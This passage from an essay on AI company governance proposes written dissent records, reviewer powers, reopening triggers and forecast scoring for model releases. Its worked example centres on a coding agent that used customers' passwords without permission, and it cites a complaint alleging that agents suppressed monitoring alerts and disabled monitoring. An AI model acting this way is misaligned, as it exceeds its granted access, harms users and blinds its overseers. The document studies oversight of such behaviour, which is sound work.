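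| Someone who did not make the decision reviews it | Some evidence from appeals courts |
| The company scores both sides later | Evidence from forecasting tournaments, but none from AI releases |

### How a release differs from a rate decision

AI companies, like central banks, make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. Some results of these decisions can be measured within weeks, such as how often users get past a model's safeguards.

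But some releases are irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the flattering update. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), other people can keep copies that it cannot recall. The company therefore needs to answer any objection to publishing the weights before it does so.

Outcomes are often secret, too. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered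 changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Outsiders know even less about models that companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that governments and the public can't reliably tell which systems these are or what worrying behaviour they show. People with inside access therefore have to do most of the checking.

Staff and models also change quickly. By the time the evidence arrives, the company may have retired the model and the objector may have left, so the entry has to make sense to people who weren't there. A person's track record on last year's models may be a poor guide to how well they will judge next year's.

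### Writing the disagreement down

The gap between what FOMC members said and how they voted is one reason to collect written views before anyone senior has spoken. Another is a 2011 experiment led by Jan Lorenz, in which people who could see one another's answers to factual questions gave more similar answers without the group becoming more accurate. Writing down a view takes a few minutes, so the case for this step is fairly strong even without a test at an AI company.

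People who agree with the release should also write down their views. Otherwise the record will leave out unopposed decisions and objections that succeeded. Asking everybody may also reduce the dissent penalty, since an engineer who has to enter a number isn't going out of her way to make trouble, but this is a guess.

Suppose a company plans to release a coding agent on 1 March and run it on its own servers. In an early test, the agent found a password in a user's files and used it without asking in 6 of 400 runs. Engineers added a monitor to block this, and the next 100 runs were clean. Most of the eight people reviewing the release think the problem is fixed, but a security engineer isn't convinced. She points out that if the monitor did nothing, there would still be a 22% chance of 100 clean runs.

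| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the agent to all paying customers on 1 March |
| Disputed claim | By 30 May, the company will confirm at least one case in which the agent used a customer's password without permission |
| Probability | Security engineer 40%, release manager 5%, the other six between 5% and 20% |
| Reasons | 100 runs are too few, and nobody has tried the monitor on real customers' files |
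| Evidence that would settle it | A search of 20,000 randomly chosen sessions, plus customers' reports |
| Alternative | Make the agent ask before it uses any stored password |
| Reply | The decision-maker's written answer to the reasons |

An objection is harder to dismiss when it includes a number and a date. Roger Boisjoly's warning about *Challenger*'s seals was less persuasive because he couldn't quantify it. But a number can also give a guess too much authority, so the record needs to include the reasons for it.

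People are most likely to neglect the evidence field. If nobody looks for unauthorised password use, the company will find none and the engineer will appear to have been wrong. A search of 20,000 sessions has an 86% chance of catching a problem that affects one session in 10,000, so finding nothing would be some evidence that the problem is rarer than that. The search also shouldn't rely only on the monitor. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI had found internally deployed agents able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

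The company should keep the model version, the test results and the relevant logs with the entry. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers retain this kind of information for incident investigators. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add records about the organisation itself, such as its assumptions about risk and who approved what. They also warn that logs of what users did raise privacy concerns, which is a reason to keep only samples and set a date for deleting them.

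### Who sees the names

The decision-makers should see the eight views without names, since they are most able to penalize an objector. The reviewer should see the names and, like an appeals court, take account of each person's usual leanings. The reviewer can also relay questions and answers between the decision-makers and the objector.

This won't hide everyone's identity, because on a team of eight, colleagues may well guess which view came from the security engineer. The fear of retaliation is also real. A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised safety concerns, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. This is only an allegation, but other engineers may hear about it and keep quiet.

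An anonymous hotline serves a different purpose from a dissent record. OpenAI introduced a hotline in 2024, and its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations. That suits an employee who thinks somebody has broken a rule, but an engineer who thinks 100 test runs are too few needs an answer from somebody who understands the tests.

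### Who can reopen the decision

The published proposals for AI companies differ on who should play the part that the full court plays in the appeals courts.

Gomez and colleagues suggest an internal audit team that reports to the board. Among other things, it could check how the company approves releases, passes concerns upwards and overrides its own controls. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, propose an oversight board for models used inside the company. They think outside experts would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees, but note that such a board may fail if somebody else can overrule or disband it.

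The audit team is better suited to review dissents, because the board that Stix and colleagues describe makes the original decision and would be hearing objections to its own judgement. An audit team may lack the technical knowledge, though, and would probably need to borrow specialists from another part of the company or from an outside evaluator such as METR. Neither proposal has had a published trial.

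Whoever does the job needs explicit powers to see the evidence, demand a written answer by a deadline, and go to the board if executives refuse. A vague role is easy to overestimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, half marks for having people who can challenge management, because the raters had to assume that the governance board described in its framework played that role.

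The company should also agree before the release on the events that will reopen it. For the coding agent, they might be:

- somebody confirms a case of unauthorised password use, even if the monitor blocked it
- the monitor stops working for more than a day
- the product team wants to give the agent new permissions
- a new test contradicts one of the reasons for approving the release
- 30 May arrives.

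Some of this would take little extra work. The EU's code of practice already requires a pre-launch report that states the foreseeable conditions under which the argument for the model's safety would no longer hold. Stix and colleagues also recommend audits after near misses and after new information about what a model can do.

The legal definitions of an incident are too narrow to serve as review triggers. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened. California's law does cover one kind of event before any harm occurs, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. One stolen password would probably not meet either definition. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have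 such systems.

Automatic alerts won't catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. So a customer's complaint or an employee's note should also be enough to prompt the reviewer to look.

The reviewer, not the product team, should decide whether one of the events has happened, to avoid the kind of misclassification that preceded both shuttle accidents.

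### From the first objection to the review

The eight reviewers submit their views on 18 February and meet two days later. The security engineer hears how the monitor works and lowers her estimate from 40% to 30%. The company keeps both figures to record how the discussion changed her estimate. The executive in charge approves the release and replies in writing that the monitor should catch anything the tests missed.

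On 9 April the product team asks to connect the agent to customers' cloud accounts. This request is one of the agreed events, so the reviewer reopens the decision and has ten working days to finish. He runs 2,000 new tests and finds three in which the agent used a password without asking. The company then makes the agent ask for permission every time, as the engineer suggested in February, and this change counts as a correction.

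On 30 May staff search the 20,000 sessions and find two cases, both from March, so the engineer was right about the disputed claim. The company may still have been right not to delay the release, if two minor cases among thousands of customers were acceptable. The reviewer has to judge that separately, preferably against a limit the company set in February.

### Scoring both sides

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The engineer's final estimate of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and the release manager's 5% scores 0.90.

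A single score mostly reflects luck, so the company should average scores over many claims. Suppose the engineer gives each of five claims a 40% chance, the manager gives each a 5% chance, and one comes true.

| | The claim that came true | Each of the other four | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, 40% each time | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Manager, 5% each time | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.18 |

The manager does slightly better overall despite dismissing the one problem that occurred. Someone who said 20% every time would have beaten them both, with a score of 0.16. If two of the five claims had come true, the engineer would have done much better, scoring 0.24 to the manager's 0.36.

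It takes a long time to tell which of two such people is the better forecaster. Suppose 30% of these claims come true in the long run, which makes the engineer the better one. After ten independent claims, she would have only about a 62% chance of having the better score, and after 40, about 80%. A company with three releases a year and three claims per release would need more than four years to reach 40. Managers shouldn't use the scores to decide promotions. Pooling the scores across teams could show sooner whether objections in general predict trouble.

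In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011, the best forecasters mostly stayed ahead from one year to the next, so these scores can measure skill. But the questions were largely about world politics, and nobody seems to have shown that the method works for model releases, which raise two further problems.

One problem with scoring forecasts is that disasters are rare. If the engineer puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and the manager puts it at 0.1%, their scores will be almost identical until a catastrophe happens. Forecasts of early signs, such as how often the monitor blocks an attempt, are more useful, just as burnt O-rings were better evidence of the space shuttle's risk than safe landings were.

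A successful objection can also prevent its own test. If the company had made the agent ask for permission from the start, nobody would have learned whether the engineer's worry was justified. The company can mark such claims as void and leave them out of the averages, but then it never scores its most persuasive dissenters. Testing the abandoned version in the lab would help a little.

### When a review is worth its cost

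A review takes time from people who could be doing something else. It is worth doing if

chance of error × chance the review catches it × loss avoided > cost of the review

Suppose a bad release does 100 units of damage, and a review takes resources worth 5 units and catches half of all errors. In the imaginary agency with 1,000 decisions, 17.4% of opposed decisions and 3.4% of unopposed ones were wrong. At those rates, reviewing an opposed decision prevents an average of 0.174 × 0.5 × 100 = 8.7 units of damage, more than the 5 units the review takes. Reviewing an unopposed decision prevents only 1.7 units. A review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%.

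In this example, the review programme is worthwhile if it uses dissent to choose which decisions to review, and wasteful if it reviews them all. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions would cost 5,000 and avoid 2,500 of damage. Reviewing only the 115 opposed decisions would cost 575 and avoid 1,000.

If a bad release could do 300 units of damage or more, the decision is worth reviewing even if nobody objected to it. A company should therefore re-examine its most dangerous models without waiting for an objection.

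The value of a review also depends on when it finishes. If the damage builds up evenly over 100 days, a review that finishes on day 60 can prevent only 40 units. Reviewing an opposed decision is then worth 3.5, which is too little to justify it. The review would have to finish by about day 42 to be worthwhile. Once the company publishes a model's weights, a review can prevent very little of the damage, so nearly all of its value depends on doing it before publication.

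Reviewers can also block good releases. Suppose they wrongly block 5% of them, losing 40 each time. The value of reviewing an opposed decision then falls by about 1.7, to 7.0, which is still more than the review's cost of 5.

These inputs are guesses, and the catch rate may be the hardest to estimate. In the opposed case, the review is worthwhile only if it catches at least about 29% of errors. A company could estimate its own catch rate by giving reviewers old cases with known flaws and counting how many of the flaws they find.

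### Legal exposure and leaks

A company's lawyers will probably dislike a dissent record. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, point out that product liability often depends on whether a company could foresee a danger and whether it knew about it. They expect general counsels to push for less candour, because honest warnings give opponents evidence.

Plaintiffs already use warnings as evidence against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites safety researchers' criticism of OpenAI to argue that the company knew its product was dangerous. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven earlier suits claiming that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings. The Florida Attorney General has made a similar allegation. A signed 40% forecast of harm would be valuable evidence for the plaintiffs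 in such a case.

There is a clear risk that lawyers will restrict what goes into a dissent record, as they have with reports on cybersecurity breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often told outside investigators not to recommend improvements after a breach, and increasingly told them not to write a final report at all. Lawyers restricted written reports further after a court made the bank Capital One hand over its report on a 2019 data theft, according to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022). Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these practices may stop companies from learning from attacks, though they relied on interviews and did not compare later breaches.

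A company that avoided written dissent would still face legal exposure. The best-known quotation in the Lines complaint, about safety taking "a backseat to shiny products", comes from a researcher's public post after he resigned. Employees can also testify about what they said in meetings. A company that took an objection seriously could also use the file to show that it had investigated and given reasons. VandeHei and Allen mention a version of this defence but don't predict that it will succeed.

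If a company ignored a good objection, the record would hurt its case in court. The law could reduce this risk. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the documents a company produces while responding to an attack, whether or not a lawyer was involved, and in return requiring the company to disclose specific evidence and analysis. Legislators could treat dissent records similarly, by shielding the forecasts and the discussion but not the test results. Until they do, a company should set its retention rules before any dispute. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion. Deleting files after such a letter would be far more damaging than most of what they contain.

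Leaks are a more manageable problem. A leaked entry about a security flaw could help an attacker, so the company should keep the technical details in a restricted file and put the claim, the probabilities and the reply in a shorter one. Each year it could publish how many objections it received, how many it reviewed and how many changed a decision. It shouldn't record the whole discussion, because the FOMC's experience suggests that people ask fewer questions when everything they say is recorded.

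### Delay, exaggeration and empty procedure

Ten working days is about an eighth of a 110-day release cycle, which matters if a competitor is close behind. The company can often release a hosted model to a few customers while the review continues, but it would have to wait to publish weights. That delay seems reasonable for a decision nobody can undo, but this is a judgement about how to weigh speed against risk.

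Employees might also exaggerate, though scoring discourages this a little. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes the risk is 20% can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.32 by claiming 60%. But an engineer who badly wants to stop a release may not care about her score. If any estimate above 10% automatically triggered a review, people would soon learn to write 11%. The reviewer should therefore read the reasons before deciding, and remember that frequent objections can make each one less credible.

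The most serious danger is that a company will record objections instead of dealing with them. It could collect every view, answer politely and still release every model on schedule.

The yearly totals would help expose this, although a few years with no changes might just be chance. If 17.4% of opposed decisions are wrong and reviews catch half of those errors, about 8.7% of reviews should lead to a change. A company would then have a 16% chance of seeing no changes in 20 reviews, but under 3% in 40. If 40 reviews lead to no changes, the board should ask outside experts to reread a sample of the files without telling them what the company decided.
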